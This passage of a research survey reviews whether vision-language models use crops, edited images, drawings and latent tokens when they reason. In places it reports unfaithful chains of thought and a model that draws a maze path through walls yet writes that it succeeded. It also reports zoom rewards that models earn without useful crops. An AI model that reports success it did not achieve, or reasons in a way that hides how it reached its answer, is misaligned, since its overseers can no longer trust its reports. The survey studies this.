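Of 2,914 chains that explicitly settled on the false answer, 742 were still followed by a correct final answer. In these cases the model typically restarted the task after the chain ended and answered from the image. This helped accuracy, but anyone reading only the chain would have predicted the wrong answer.

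### Teaching a model to recheck

If a model already attends to the right object, more attention may not help. Lyu and colleagues tried two ways of increasing it in InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B, and recovery changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. This doesn't refute the 18-point gain in the picture-swap test, which used a different model and a long chain instead of one sentence. Shi and colleagues also used a different method, doubling the attention weights in every layer. One of Lyu and colleagues' two methods doubled the raw scores from which the weights are calculated, and only in the middle layers. Doubling a negative score makes it more negative, so this can reduce attention to parts of the image.

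The second remedy added "Let me check this condition against the image" after the inserted false sentence. Recovery on photographs rose for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points, and ERNIE gained almost 30 points on charts. But the prompt also led some models to doubt correct steps. Qwen3.6-35B's recovery on charts fell by 14.5 points, and when the inserted sentence was true, the model lost about a fifth of its correct answers on charts. On one question, it checked a true statement against the chart and then answered "True" instead of calculating the required difference.

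Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained the two models on chains that begin with a false sentence, check it against the image, and reach the right answer. As a control, they trained copies on the same questions with true opening sentences. They tested all versions on 750 other items.

| Recovery (%) | Before training | Trained on true openings | Trained on recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.1 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
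| InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image" added | 43.8 | 63.9 | 87.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 70.3 | 58.8 | 85.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image" added | 54.8 | 57.2 | 82.8 |

The control rules out extra practice as the main explanation. The improvement also carried over to the first-person wording, which was not in the training examples, and both models still answered correctly more than 93% of the time when the inserted sentence was true. However, the training and test items were of the same kinds, and the false sentence always came at the start, so the result doesn't establish that the models would catch their own mistakes halfway through a long chain.

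*MIRA* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes an image, and GPT-5.4 alters a detail that matters for the answer. The model's response then begins with the altered description, followed in half of the attempts by a remark such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image". The model receives a reward for a correct answer and a smaller bonus for also rejecting the false detail and restoring the true one.

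Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 47.8% to 52.9%. A rival method trained from the same model reached 51.4%, so reinforcement learning in general may account for much of the gain. Benchmark accuracy is only indirect evidence of better checking.

Another approach is to have the model describe the image before it sees the misleading text, and then weigh the two descriptions. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) uses this method for false descriptions supplied with the image. It worked better than considering the image and text together for five of six models.

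A model can't describe the image before reading a chain it has already written, but Fan and colleagues found a way to stop it from reading the old chain afterwards. They add a new request to answer from the current image, and block all attention from that request and the new response to the old chain. In the picture-swap test, this reduced how often five Qwen models repeated the old wrong answer from 39% to 4% and raised correct answers from 35% to 54%. The request alone gave no reliable gain, which is hard to reconcile with the large improvement Shi and colleagues got from a user's message on the same pictures. Each model had already answered all of its test questions correctly from the new picture alone, so deleting the old chain and starting again would probably have worked better still.

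## Does the model use the crops and marked-up images it asks for?

When a model zooms in on part of a picture, it selects that evidence itself, so one might expect it to use the returned image. Researchers test this by replacing that image and checking whether the answer changes.

### Replacing a crop with the wrong part of the picture

Liu and colleagues ran this test on DeepEyes and on Pixel-Reasoner, another open model trained with reinforcement learning to zoom in. They measured a visual effect, which is the change in accuracy when wrong crops replace the real ones, and a textual effect, which is the change in accuracy when the text contains a mistake.

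To make a wrong crop, they randomly shifted and rescaled the model's box until it barely overlapped the original (an intersection over union below 0.1). To corrupt the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake, such as a wrong colour taken from the other answer options, and repeat it wherever the detail came up.

| Change in accuracy (points) | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, mistake in the text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
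| DeepEyes, wrong crops | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, mistake in the text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

None of the visual effects in the table is statistically significant. On V*, DeepEyes answered a net two fewer of the 191 questions correctly when given wrong crops. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object inside them, also had little effect.

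The comparison with text is somewhat unfair, though. A mistake inserted in the text gives the model a particular wrong answer, while a misplaced crop usually just leaves out evidence that the model still has in the full image. The small effects of the visual changes therefore show only that these models could answer without the crop.

Many of the real crops were also poor evidence. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the crops and the question, and counted the crops as sufficient if it answered correctly. This test matched human annotators' judgments of sufficiency about 91% of the time. On V*, the crops were sufficient in 59.4% of DeepEyes's chains and 41.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's. DeepEyes answered 89.0% of the V* questions correctly, so at least a quarter of its answers must have been right without a crop that could support them. Its crops covered less than 1% of the image on average. They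 were sufficient for 85.4% of questions about one object but only 19.4% of questions about how two objects relate, probably because such a small crop rarely shows both.

### Rewarding what the crop shows

Liu and colleagues blame the training reward. Like DeepEyes's zoom bonus, Pixel-Reasoner's "curiosity" reward encourages zooming whatever the crop contains.

They tested this diagnosis by training the same starting model with different rewards. When the reward covered only the answer and the layout, 28.8% of chains on V* had sufficient crops. When the curiosity reward was added, only 7.9% did. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for including crops can make their content worse.

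Their alternative rewards crops that are sufficient for the answer and as small as possible:

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{layout}} + 0.5 \cdot s \cdot m$$

Here $s$ is 1 if a second VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor $m$ rewards small crops. It is the average number of image tokens across all attempts at the question, divided by the number in this attempt, capped at 2.

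Suppose the attempts at one question use 400 image tokens on average. An attempt with a sufficient crop of 200 tokens earns a bonus of 1, and one with a sufficient crop of 800 tokens earns 0.25. An insufficient crop earns no bonus, however small. The size factor was necessary because without it, the model learned to select the entire picture as its crop, usually twice.

The full reward produced much better crops. On V*, 75.9% of chains had sufficient crops, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, and accuracy was 91.1% compared with 85.9%. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.66 points, or seven of 191 questions. But the average effect was not significant on either HR-Bench test, or on V* when noise replaced the crops.

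So the evidence that the model relies more on its crops is much weaker than the evidence that the crops improved. The reward may explain this, because it depends on whether the second VLM can answer from the crop. The model in training can therefore get the bonus for a good crop and still base its own answer on the full image.

Zhao and colleagues tested how their own zooming model, FaithTWI, responds to a bad crop by replacing only the first crop and having human annotators read what the model wrote next. When the crop showed the wrong region, FaithTWI detected that the target was missing and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases. It always did so when the crop was plain grey or black. The second zoom returned a real crop, and the model usually found the target and answered.

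FaithTWI's behaviour shows a problem with using accuracy to measure reliance on crops. A model that checks its crops carefully and can zoom again may lose no more accuracy than one that ignores them.

### Training models that never receive the crop

If a model has learned to expect crops, removing them might lower its accuracy only because the situation is unfamiliar. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, avoided this problem by training a model that never receives them. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 worked examples of tool use. In both training and testing, one copy received the returned images and the other received a short note saying that the image output had been skipped.

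The two copies scored almost the same on V*, 78.5% with the images and 78.0% without. Shao and colleagues conclude that the text of the tool call makes the crop redundant. Before any crop comes back, the model has written down where to look and what to look for, and they argue that this "scaffold" guides it to the answer.

Their own baseline undermines that conclusion. The table also gives averages over six benchmarks, with those for the original model calculated from their figures.

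| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy (%) | V* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, answering directly | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Original model, in the tool-calling format | 62.8 | 60.8 |
| Trained with returned images | 78.5 | 69.8 |
| Trained without returned images | 78.0 | 71.2 |

The original model did better than both trained copies when it answered directly from the picture, so there is no gain over direct answering to attribute to the text or the crops. Training improved accuracy within the tool-calling format, but much of that improvement may come from learning to handle the format.

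Three further experiments also fail to support the conclusion. In the first, Shao and colleagues trained models on 9,500 examples without returned images and varied the text of the tool calls. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 73.1% with the full text, 66.3% without the code that specifies the crop, and 61.8% without the reasoning. When they removed both, accuracy was 71.6%, and on V* it was higher than with the full text (79.1% compared with 77.0%), even though the two separate drops suggest that both parts matter. They explain this by saying that the model with empty calls had gone back to answering directly. That is plausible, but if so, the model trained on the full text may also be answering mainly from the picture.

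In the second experiment, they shuffled the coordinates so that the training examples contained boxes from other pictures. A model trained on these scored 78.6%, compared with 78.3% for one trained on the correct boxes. If the text helped by teaching the model where to look, wrong locations should have lowered the score. But both models answered directly in this test, so it doesn't show how coordinates affect an answer when the model writes them itself.

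In the third experiment, Gemini 3 Flash received the question and the text written before the first crop, but no image. It answered 73.1% of 1,000 questions correctly, and 73.5% when it had the image instead of the text. But that image was the original picture, so the experiment didn't test whether the text can replace a crop. The text also included reasoning about the picture that may already have described what the question asked about.

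Shao and colleagues then continued training both copies with reinforcement learning, without a bonus for using tools. The copy that received images stopped calling tools entirely, as DeepEyes did without its bonus. The copy that received only the note still called them on about 75% of questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that the first copy stopped because answering directly could earn as much reward. Each result comes from a single run.

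The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion: on these benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from receiving the crops it asked for.

### Tool use or better perception?

Models like DeepEyes score higher than the models they started from. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) measures how much of this improvement depends on the zoom tool by also testing models without it. Shao and colleagues estimate that over 70% of the improvement remains. Training also reduced how often the tool led the model to a wrong answer, but did little to help the model use the tool to solve problems it couldn't solve without it. This fits the earlier comparison on V*, where training DeepEyes's starting model with text-only chains gave nearly the same gain as training it with crops.

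Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, reached a similar conclusion about Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to crop images or calculate. In one case, an agent was asked what a glove was made of. Its code only reloaded the original picture, so the tool call in its chain gave it no new evidence for its answer.

Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved without them, either by the same model with its tools switched off or by a separate model trained on text-only chains. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. These percentages slightly overstate what a single model can do without tools, because a problem counted if either tool-free model solved it.

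It is fairer to compare each agent only with its own tool-free version. Among questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools changed 9.3% of answers from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Some answers would change on any second attempt, so even these figures probably overstate how often the tools mattered.

Guo and colleagues also had the agent answer using only one part of each tool call, either the code or the returned result. They counted how often the outcome (right or wrong) matched the original run. On real-world images, DeepEyesV2's outcome matched 90.0% of the time with only the code, but 82.8% with only the result, about the same as with tools switched off (82.9%).

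This is better evidence than Shao and colleagues provide that the text of a tool call can influence the answer. It doesn't show that the influence is useful, since DeepEyesV2 gained little from its tools overall. Thyme matched its original outcomes more than 99% of the time in both conditions, but it had called tools on only 255 of these questions, compared with 2,195 for DeepEyesV2.

### Models that react to a wrong crop

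Most of these results come from models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and newer models behave differently. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with the same corruption. Each time a model asked for a crop, they returned one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. The table shows accuracy on V* and how often the models used all their permitted calls when every crop was wrong.

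| V* (%) | Direct answer | Real crops | Wrong crops | Used up all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |

DeepEyes's performance didn't improve with real crops or drop with wrong ones. Wrong crops caused performance to collapse in Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models. Their reasoning chains often included statements that the crop didn't match the request, and the models kept zooming until they ran out of calls, in many cases without giving an answer.

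The collapse in accuracy exaggerates how much these models need their crops. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no crops, so the missing evidence can't by itself explain a fall to 23.6%. When Wang, Peng and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below the level with real crops. The remaining loss may come from the missing evidence or from filling the chain with irrelevant pictures.

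A second experiment avoids this problem by changing one crop at a time. Before and after a call, the researchers read off the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. Let $g$ be the probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong one. The contribution of the crop's content is then

$$\text{gain} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{wrong crop}}$$

The text and the tool call are identical in both cases, so any difference must come from the crop. On V*, the average gain was 0.05 for DeepEyes and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The gain was practically zero in 81% of DeepEyes's calls. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the model already strongly favoured the right answer before it received the crop ($g$ above 0.95), which left almost no room for improvement. In its remaining calls, the average gain was 0.55, so Qwen3-VL-8B evidently uses its crops when it is unsure.

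DeepEyes's results also help explain why a useless crop can look useful. Its $g$ rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a wrong one, so most of the rise came from something other than the crop's content. The text of the call could have caused it, as Shao and colleagues would predict. Or, because DeepEyes was trained to zoom before answering, its probabilities may be less reliable when it is forced to answer early.

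### Marked-up images with false evidence

A misplaced crop deprives a model of the evidence it asked for. In *See2Think*, Yan and colleagues went further and returned images that contained false evidence. Their 1,200 problems cover diagrams and puzzles, computer-generated 3D scenes, and real-world images. They compared four conditions. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought in text. In the second, it requested edits, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line, but received nothing back. In the third, image-editing software made the edits and returned the edited image. In the fourth, the software returned a natural-looking image with key evidence altered.

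In one 3D scene, o3 had to count the objects that stood in a certain relation to another object. It counted two when given the proper edit and five when the image contained false markers.

| Accuracy on 3D scenes (%) | Text chain | Edits requested, none returned | Edits returned | False edits returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
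| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 40.0 |

False edits lowered accuracy on 3D scenes by an average of 13.6 points compared with ordinary edits. The loss was 13 to 19.5 points for three of the models but only 5 for GPT-5.5. On diagrams and real-world images, the average loss was less than half a point.

Yan and colleagues also counted how often the answer itself changed. Across all 1,200 problems, it changed in 32.7% of cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 50.6% to 54.2% for the others. Some of these answers might have changed anyway, because the models were wrong on about half of the problems, and wrong answers to open-ended questions can easily vary from one attempt to the next. We can't tell how many without a repeat of the ordinary condition.

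The false edits also varied in quality. In a human check of 120 of them, 68 (56.7%) met every criterion, such as being plausible and altering something relevant. In those 68 cases, across all kinds of problem, false edits lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. This suggests that the overall averages understate the effect of a well-made false image, although that drop is only six problems.

### Why a model can depend on images that don't help

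These models depended on the returned images in 3D scenes but gained little from them. To find out why, Yan and colleagues scored three parts of the process separately. For each chain in the ordinary condition, GPT-5.4 picked the most important visual step and gave each part 0, 0.5 or 1:

- Did the requested edit target something relevant to the question?
- Did the returned image show what the model had requested?
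- Did the later reasoning use what was in the returned image?

The models almost always made a relevant request, with average scores of 0.96 to 0.99, but the software often carried it out badly, with scores of 0.59 to 0.63. Scores for using the result ranged from 0.69 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.87 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemini was the most accurate of the four models and Qwen the least, so higher scores for using the result didn't go with better answers.

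Two people reviewed 240 of these judgments and considered at least 93% of each kind reasonable or partly reasonable. A more demanding test checked whether false edits reduced accuracy more in chains with higher scores for use, as they should if the scores measure real dependence. They did on 3D scenes, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points for chains scored 0, 10.3 for those scored 0.5, and 15.5 for those scored 1. The other kinds of problem showed no such steady pattern, so a high score on them may only mean that the text mentions the returned image.

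Bad editing explains some of the missing benefit. On 3D scenes, seeing a completely wrong edit turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, for a net loss of 9.3 points compared with requesting an edit and getting nothing back. Fully correct edits gave a net gain of only 0.3 points. A false highlight can mislead the model about the scene, but a correct one adds no new information because the object was already visible in the original picture.

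### Questions that require a closer look

Zooming in can provide new information if a detail is too small for the model to make out in the full picture. Most of the crop experiments used the V* benchmark. The models in Wang, Peng and colleagues' study answered 80% to 84% of its questions correctly without zooming, so crops could make little difference there even if a model used them well.

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions that require a closer look at pictures of crowded streets, bookshelves, maps and documents. For 99% of the questions, the relevant region covers no more than 1% of the picture. All nine models tested scored below 20% without a zoom tool. With the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 16.3% to 56.0% and GPT-5.4 from 14.3% to 31.2%. Qwen3-VL-235B gained only about three points and zoomed far less often than the others. The majority answer of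 three people was right 63.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the crops with black images of the same size and found that success on these questions depended on what the real crops showed. So these models can use crops, at least when the answer isn't available from the full picture.

These studies therefore disagree partly because they use different tasks and partly because they test different models. The same wrong crops that left DeepEyes's accuracy unchanged made Qwen3-VL-8B zoom in repeatedly. Wrong crops lowered Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy by about 2 points on V*, but by 15 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a test on real-world images where real crops had raised its accuracy by 10. Results from DeepEyes on V* are thus a poor guide to newer models or harder images.

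The results also depend on how the returned image is corrupted. A model can recognise a black image or a misplaced crop as a failure and ignore it. After a misplaced crop, it can also zoom again if the experiment allows it. A plausible image with false evidence has no such obvious sign of failure, so it is the best test of whether the model will follow a returned image over the original.

A stronger experiment would combine the last two designs, which none of these studies did. It would ask questions that a model can't answer from the full picture, then return a realistic crop that supports a specific wrong answer. If the model gave that answer, the crop must have determined it. If it didn't, the experimenters could rule out that it had read the right answer from the original image.

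## Do images that a model draws help it reason?

A crop shows part of a picture the model already has, but some problems depend on a picture that doesn't exist yet. Suppose someone folds a sheet of paper twice, punches a hole through all the layers, and asks how many holes the unfolded sheet will have. The input shows only the folded sheet. A person might sketch the unfolded one. For other problems, they might draw a rotated shape or add a line to a geometry diagram.

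### The case for drawing

In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that pictures suit such problems better than words do. A picture records shapes and positions precisely, and models' training data contains many videos of paper folding and objects turning, but few detailed written descriptions of either.

They tested this with BAGEL, an open model that can write text and generate images in the same chain of thought. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions to seven kinds of problem. Some solutions showed each intermediate state as a picture, some described it in text (for example, as a grid of symbols), and some left it out.

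Solutions with pictures gave the best accuracy on paper folding, tracking a bouncing ball, following instructions that rearrange a set of objects, and working out how a stack of cubes looks from another side. They also helped with some questions about camera positions in real scenes. They gave no clear advantage on mazes or Sokoban, a game where the player pushes a box to a target.

On paper folding, training with pictures matched training with text grids while using less than a quarter of the examples. For the cube stacks, Wu and colleagues also compared the intermediate views with the correct ones, ignoring colour. The drawn views scored above 50%, while the text grids scored nearly zero. The ball and rearranged-object tasks had no version with the states written out, so their results show only that drawing beat chains that omitted the states.

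Their theory includes a limit on what drawing can add. Let $V$ be the input image, $D$ the drawings so far, $T$ the question and earlier text, and $S$ the next reasoning step. If images fully reveal the state of the problem and every action has only one possible outcome, then

$$I(D; S \mid V, T) = 0$$

The drawings contain no information about the next step that the input and the text don't already determine. Wu and colleagues use this to explain the maze results. But the same seems true of paper folding, where the folds and the punched hole determine what the unfolded sheet looks like. Drawing still helps there, probably because BAGEL can draw the next state more easily than it can work it out in text. For mazes, it may not need to do either. After fine-tuning on chains with the coordinates masked, the current position could still be recovered almost perfectly from its internal vectors.

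Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkMorph*, also fine-tuned BAGEL and compared reasoning chains made of text, images, or both. The images showed a route through a grid, a reassembled jigsaw, or a copy of the input with the relevant part highlighted.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Text only | Images only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through a grid | 0.8 | 49.2 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
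| Jigsaw puzzles | 35.0 | 63.5 | 61.3 | 73.8 |
| V* | 55.5 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
| Bar charts | 62.1 | 81.7 | 73.1 | 79.8 |

Drawing helped most with routes and jigsaws, and text alone was slightly better for charts. Gu and colleagues' result for routes seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result for mazes. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote Gu and colleagues' text solutions by attempting the problems itself, so some may be wrong. Wu and colleagues built their maze solutions from rule-based templates.

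### Drawing without special training

Both studies trained BAGEL on pictures suited to each task. *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton and Meta, tested existing models without such training. A VLM reads the question and writes a hint, one or two sentences describing a picture that would help, such as the first image rotated by 30 degrees. An image generator then draws that picture from the hint and the original image. The VLM then answers the question, given the original image, the hint and the drawing.

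The experiment tested 13 pairings: three open VLMs with four image generators each, and Gemini 3 Flash with Google's Nano-Banana. Across ten tasks, accuracy was lower with drawing than with direct answers in 106 of 130 comparisons, and the average change was −3.7 points. The loss was largest on V*, averaging 21.0 points. Gemini had the highest accuracy on most tasks without drawing, but drawing reduced its accuracy the most, by an average of 6.9 points.

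The one clear exception was a set of questions about whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 pairings, by up to 23.8 points, and stayed the same for Gemini. Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing helps here because the questions are hypothetical, so a picture of the object in place shows the scene they describe. On the same benchmark's questions about the existing scene, accuracy fell in 12 pairings.

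They also tested two models that draw their own images. BAGEL gained 25.7 points on the questions about fit and 8.1 on MathVista, but lost accuracy on the other eight tasks. Janus-Pro-7B also lost accuracy on eight tasks, including 9.5 points on the questions about fit.

### Separating the drawing from the hint

These comparisons combine the effects of writing a hint, adding a second picture, and the drawing itself. Yu and colleagues separated these effects for one pairing, Qwen3-VL-8B with the generator FLUX.1-Kontext, by keeping the hint and the conversation the same and changing only the added picture.

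| Accuracy (%) | V* | Would it fit? | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, no added picture | 60.2 | 59.0 | 39.9 |
| Hint, original repeated | 58.6 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| Hint, drawing added | 49.7 | 61.0 | 39.8 |

On V*, compared with the hint alone, the drawing made 28 right answers wrong and corrected 8 wrong ones. Repeating the original image did little harm, so the problem was what the drawing showed, not just the addition of another image.

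But the drawing may have caused less of the overall loss than it seems. Qwen3-VL-8B got 81.6% of the V* questions right when it answered directly, but only 60.2% after writing a hint and receiving no picture. The two runs used somewhat different settings, but a gap this large suggests that writing the hint caused much of the loss.

The evidence for the exception is also weaker than the main results suggest. On the 105 questions about fit, the drawing led to only two more correct answers than the hint alone, which could easily be chance. The same pairing had gained 8.9 points over direct answers in the main experiment. Other pairings gained more, but they didn't have this control. A picture of an object in place might also make a model more likely to answer "yes", whether or not the object would fit.

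Yu and colleagues then compared drawn crops with real ones on 43 V* questions where the hint included an explicit instruction to crop or zoom. With the hint alone, the model answered 30 questions correctly (69.8%). Adding a crop cut from the original pixels raised this to 31 (72.1%), while adding the generator's version lowered it to 22 (51.2%).

Giving Qwen3-VL-8B the correct picture raised its accuracy by 2.5 points on jigsaws, 5.1 on mazes and 2.1 on multi-step problems. Giving it a generated drawing instead lowered its accuracy by 1.1, 4.7 and 2.1 points, respectively.

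To see where the process goes wrong, they also labelled 10 to 20 failures from each of several benchmarks. The hint was at fault in 66%, the drawing in 28% and the final inference in 6%. On charts and V*, the hint often identified the right detail, but the generator did not preserve it in the drawing. On spatial questions and puzzles, the hint often specified an unhelpful picture, such as a generic zoom.

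That 6% probably understates how much trouble models have using a good picture, because an example with a bad picture doesn't test what the model would have done with a good one. On the mazes, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong 55% of the time without a picture, and supplying the correct one reduced its error rate by only about 5 percentage points.

Longer reasoning and repeated edits to the drawing didn't reliably help either. Drawing still lowered accuracy when Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned at length. With up to ten successive edits, accuracy on charts and MathVista stayed below that of direct answers. On ERQA, a set of questions about situations a robot might face, it rose from 42.5% to 45.5%, a gain of only 12 questions out of 400.

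### A drawing can introduce false evidence

A drawing can add, change or remove objects. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the original photograph contains a small blue stool and the drawing shows a large white one. A crop can miss the stool, but everything it shows comes from the original. In *See2Think*, even software that was only asked to mark up an image often marked it up badly.

A mistake in a model's drawing can make its reasoning harder to check. Suppose the model draws a stool as white when it is another colour in the original photograph. The model then looks at the drawing, writes "the stool is white", and answers "white". That sentence describes the drawing correctly, and the chain may also be faithful, because the drawing did determine the answer. A reader can find the error only by comparing the drawing with the photograph.

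Even that comparison isn't enough when the drawing is supposed to differ from the input. If a model draws a folded sheet unfolded, for example, the reader has to work out what the unfolded sheet should look like. A program can do this for puzzles with fixed rules, but there may be no way to check a drawing of the hidden side of a real room without another photograph.

*Model Guides You How to Draw* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an inaccurate drawing led to a wrong answer. A version of BAGEL trained on maths problems redrew a geometry diagram as an irregular shape that didn't close. In the text that followed, 92% of the tokens attended more to the drawing than to the original diagram, and the model based its answer on an edge that existed only in the drawing.

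The text can also contradict the drawing. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a maze in which the drawn path doesn't follow the written plan and passes through walls. The model then writes that the path reaches the end without hitting any walls. The drawing makes the mistake visible but doesn't explain why the model reported success.

### Training the answer to use the drawing

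In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) try to stop models from ignoring their own drawings. The model BAGEL receives two photographs of a room taken from different positions and a question, such as which side of the sofa the lamp is on. It draws a panorama that joins the two views, then answers. With ordinary training, it can learn to draw a good panorama but still answer from the photographs without using it.

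Their method, View Dropout, makes that harder. During training, it hides a random rectangle covering half of one photograph from the answer, but not from the drawing process:

$$M_{qk} = -\infty \quad \text{for } q \text{ in the answer and } k \text{ in the hidden region}$$

$M_{qk}$ is added to the score that determines how much attention token $q$ gives to token $k$, so a value of $-\infty$ reduces that attention to zero. The answer should have to use the panorama to recover the missing part of the room. The hiding starts only after 500 training steps and increases gradually, because the model first has to learn what to draw.

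Yang and colleagues trained BAGEL on about 8,000 questions about computer-generated rooms and tested it on five other benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 35.1% after training without drawings, 37.6% after ordinary training with panoramas, and 40.0% after training with panoramas and View Dropout. The gain was smaller for two other kinds of drawing, at 0.7 points for views from above and 0.9 points for pictures that mark matching objects.

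A second model, SenseNova-U1, rose from 34.2% to 36.7% with View Dropout, but it had scored 35.1% before any training. On the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, it beat a version trained without drawings by only half a point.

To test whether the answer depended on the panorama, the researchers let BAGEL finish drawing it and then blocked the answer's attention to it. This barely changed accuracy after ordinary training, but lowered it more after View Dropout on three of the four benchmarks tested. The photographs were fully visible in both cases, so this is good evidence that View Dropout made the model rely more on its drawing.

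But when an answer depends on a drawing, errors in the drawing can make the answer wrong. Yang and colleagues gave a separate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, a panorama as a third image alongside two photographs. Correct panoramas raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 67.5%. Panoramas drawn by BAGEL after View Dropout left it at 56.7%, because they helped with distances and directions but made the model worse at recognising which object appeared in both photographs.

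Li and colleagues try to improve how BAGEL draws pictures and reads them, without rewarding the final answer. They first replace a picture in a correct solution with a wrong one and train the model to point out the error in text, then either continue or redraw the picture. They then use reinforcement learning to reward drawings that another VLM judges equivalent to the correct picture for that step.

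Average accuracy on four kinds of puzzle, with a separate model trained for each, rose from 25.4% to 67.2% after the first training stage and to 71.0% after the second. The comparison lacks a model trained only on the correct solutions, so much of the first gain may come from ordinary practice on the puzzles. The second stage raised the share of drawings judged correct from 64.7% to 70.9% but slightly lowered the score for reading them, from 65.5% to 64.5%.

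### Deciding when to draw

A model could also avoid bad drawings by drawing less often. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-VL choose whether to request a drawing, it did so on only 2% to 12% of questions, and its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of its accuracy without drawings.

Gao and colleagues looked for a way to tell which drawings are worth finishing. Using the maths version of BAGEL, they compared the model's answer after each drawing with its answer when they cancelled the drawing but kept the earlier text. The drawing changed a wrong answer to a right one in 27.1% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 25.5%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the same problem often had helpful drawings in some attempts and harmful ones in others.

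Their method, AdaViG, requires no training. The model produces a drawing by gradually removing noise over 50 steps, and AdaViG decides after the fifth whether to continue. Let $a_{\text{text}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ be the attention the unfinished drawing gives to the earlier text and to the original image. The first measure is

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{a_{\text{text}}}{a_{\text{text}} + a_{\text{image}}}$$

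A low value suggests that the model has no clear written plan for the drawing. The second measure is how much the model attends to the image encoder's representation of the original image. When this is low, the drawing is more likely to depart from the original. AdaViG cancels the drawing only if both measures are low.

Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 47.1% to 50.5%, and the largest gain was 5.7 points. Gao and colleagues also compared simpler rules on three of these benchmarks. The averages, calculated from their figures, were 51.8% when the model drew freely, 51.2% when it never drew, 52.0% when they cancelled half of the drawings at random, and 56.0% with AdaViG. Choosing between drawings this way shouldn't have helped if their effects were due only to chance.

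AdaViG also cut the total time per problem by 15% to 46%. Drawing had taken up more than half of the total on average, which is one reason some researchers replace drawings with hidden vectors.

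## Do hidden visual tokens do any reasoning?

A single drawing can add about 1,000 tokens to a model's chain. *Oddin* (Ko, Kim and Kang, 2026) replaces each intermediate drawing with four latent visual tokens, which are vectors that never become words or pixels. This greatly reduces computation, but a reader can't tell by looking at the vectors whether they serve the same purpose as the drawing.

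### How models learn to produce the vectors

In the usual design, a special marker in the text switches the model from generating words to feeding its internal vectors back as input, typically for 6 to 12 steps. After a closing marker, it resumes generating text.

To give these vectors a target, developers pair each training question with a helper image. For a question about the orange bar in a chart, this might be a crop of that bar. An image encoder turns the helper image into a few target vectors, and training minimises

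$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z, x) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k)$$

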